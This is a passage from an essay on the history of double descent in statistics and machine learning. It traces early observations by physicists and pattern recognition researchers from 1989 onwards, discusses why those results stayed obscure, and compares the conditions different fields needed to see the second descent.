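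All these tools fail at p = n, whether they measure error at old inputs or new ones, which favours Belkin and colleagues' explanation. Statisticians could still have tested models with p > n. Penrose had described the minimum-norm solution in 1956, and they could have estimated its error without any shortcut by refitting it n times, leaving out one example each time. But they had no reason to try this from Tukey's formula, because an error that climbs towards infinity as p approaches n looks like a warning to use fewer features rather than the first half of a peak.

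Evaluating predictors on new inputs was also standard in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well learned predictors generalise, and common in nonparametric regression. Machine learning researchers routinely tested on new data, and for a long time they too accepted the U-shaped curve. In-sample scoring therefore cannot explain why these fields missed the second descent.

### Sightings from 1989 onwards

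Some researchers observed double descent before 2019. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a letter to the journal that had published the 2019 paper, collects earlier examples from physics and pattern recognition. All of them involve classifiers trained by minimum-norm linear regression, which physicists called the pseudo-inverse solution and pattern recognition researchers called the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant.

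| Year | Researchers | What they showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Vallet, Cailton and Refregier | Test error against the number of examples, on artificial data, with a peak |
| 1990 | Opper, Kinzel and colleagues | A proof, for very large models in particular settings, that performance improves on moving away from n/p = 1 |
| 1993 | Watkin, Rau and Biehl | A physics review that plots error against n/p |
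| 1998 | Raudys and Duin | A theoretical analysis of the peak for the pseudo-Fisher discriminant |
| 1998 | Skurichina and Duin | Adding purely random features at p = n can improve performance |
| 2000 | Duin | Error against the number of features, on real data |

The physicists came very close to the modern view of double descent. They treated the ratio of examples to parameters as the important quantity, so their plots apply whether the number of examples or the number of parameters changes. A model with twice as many parameters as examples is at n/p = 0.5, past the peak in test error. Skurichina and Duin's result is the most surprising of the early ones because their extra features carried no information. It can be explained by the fact that, at p = n, adding even a random feature increases the smallest singular value of the training data.

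Duin's curves from 2000 are the closest match to those Belkin and colleagues published in 2019. Loog and colleagues invite readers to compare Duin's curves with the 2019 plot for random Fourier features, and say Duin was the first to show such curves on real data.

Even specialists were slow to learn of this work. In December 2019, Nakkiran and Neal each dated similar behaviour to a 1995 paper by Opper. Belkin and colleagues cited a 1997 paper by Bös and Opper for neural networks, but not the earlier results on linear classifiers. Papers on double descent now cite the older work. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, for example, cites Vallet, Opper and Duin.

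### Why the early results did not spread

Loog and colleagues do not explain why these findings remained obscure, but their letter offers some clues. The peak could easily pass for a defect of one method with a known cure. Vallet and colleagues had already shown in 1989 that regularisation helps. In the experiments by Duin and Skurichina, the linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, had no peak. The physicists' calculations gave the same result for a closely related classifier. Someone who wanted good predictions could simply switch methods. (Later work did find a peak with the squared hinge loss, a loss used in some support vector machines, according to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review by Tom Viering and Marco Loog.)

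The name may also have made the effect harder to recognize. Pattern recognition researchers called it "peaking", a word they also used for the familiar harm from using too many features. In their review, Viering and Loog warn readers not to confuse the two, although the same instability can produce a peak along either axis. An outsider who read a report of peaking would not have learned that error falls again afterwards.

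The biggest change was probably in what people wanted to explain. In the 1990s, a second descent in a linear classifier was a curiosity. By 2019, large neural networks were fitting their training data almost exactly and still predicting well, which textbook theory seemed to rule out. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* similarly credits the physicists with first observing double descent and later researchers with recognising what it meant for modern machine learning.

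Besides naming double descent, Belkin and colleagues showed it in two-layer networks and random forests in 2019, and Loog and colleagues accept that these results go significantly beyond minimum-norm regression. The forest result is now less convincing, because its second descent begins where the experimenters switched from growing one tree to averaging many.

### Two conditions for seeing the curve

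To find the second descent in linear regression, researchers had to test at new inputs and fit models past the interpolation threshold with little or no regularisation. The fields differed in which of these they did.

| Field | Tested at new inputs | Fitted past p = n with little or no regularisation | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression theory based on Cp and optimism | no | rarely | U-shaped curve |
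| Stein, Tukey, Breiman and Freedman | yes | no | the rise towards p = n |
| Nonparametric regression | often | rarely | U-shaped curve |
| Physics of learning, from 1989 | yes | yes | the full peak |
| Pattern recognition, from 1998 | yes | yes | the full peak |

The second row is close to a natural experiment. Stein, Tukey and their successors used the right test on the wrong range of models and found only half the peak, so changing the test alone was not enough. In the first row, changing the models alone would not have been enough either, because the in-sample curve is flat past the threshold.

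Curth's "at least as important" therefore overstates how much the focus on fixed designs contributed to the delay. Every statistical tradition in the table stayed below the threshold or regularised its models, but only some scored them in-sample. Fixed-design scoring is a good explanation for something narrower, which is why the textbook account of bias and variance seemed so secure. At the training inputs, that account fits least squares and nearest neighbours on both sides of the threshold.

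The two causes may also have reinforced each other, since statisticians who saw a flat in-sample curve had little reason to try larger models. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because both sides argue from well-known methods and books, and neither counts how often statisticians before 2019 fitted models past the threshold and then scored them only at the training inputs. If they rarely did, in-sample scoring hid few second descents that they could otherwise have seen.
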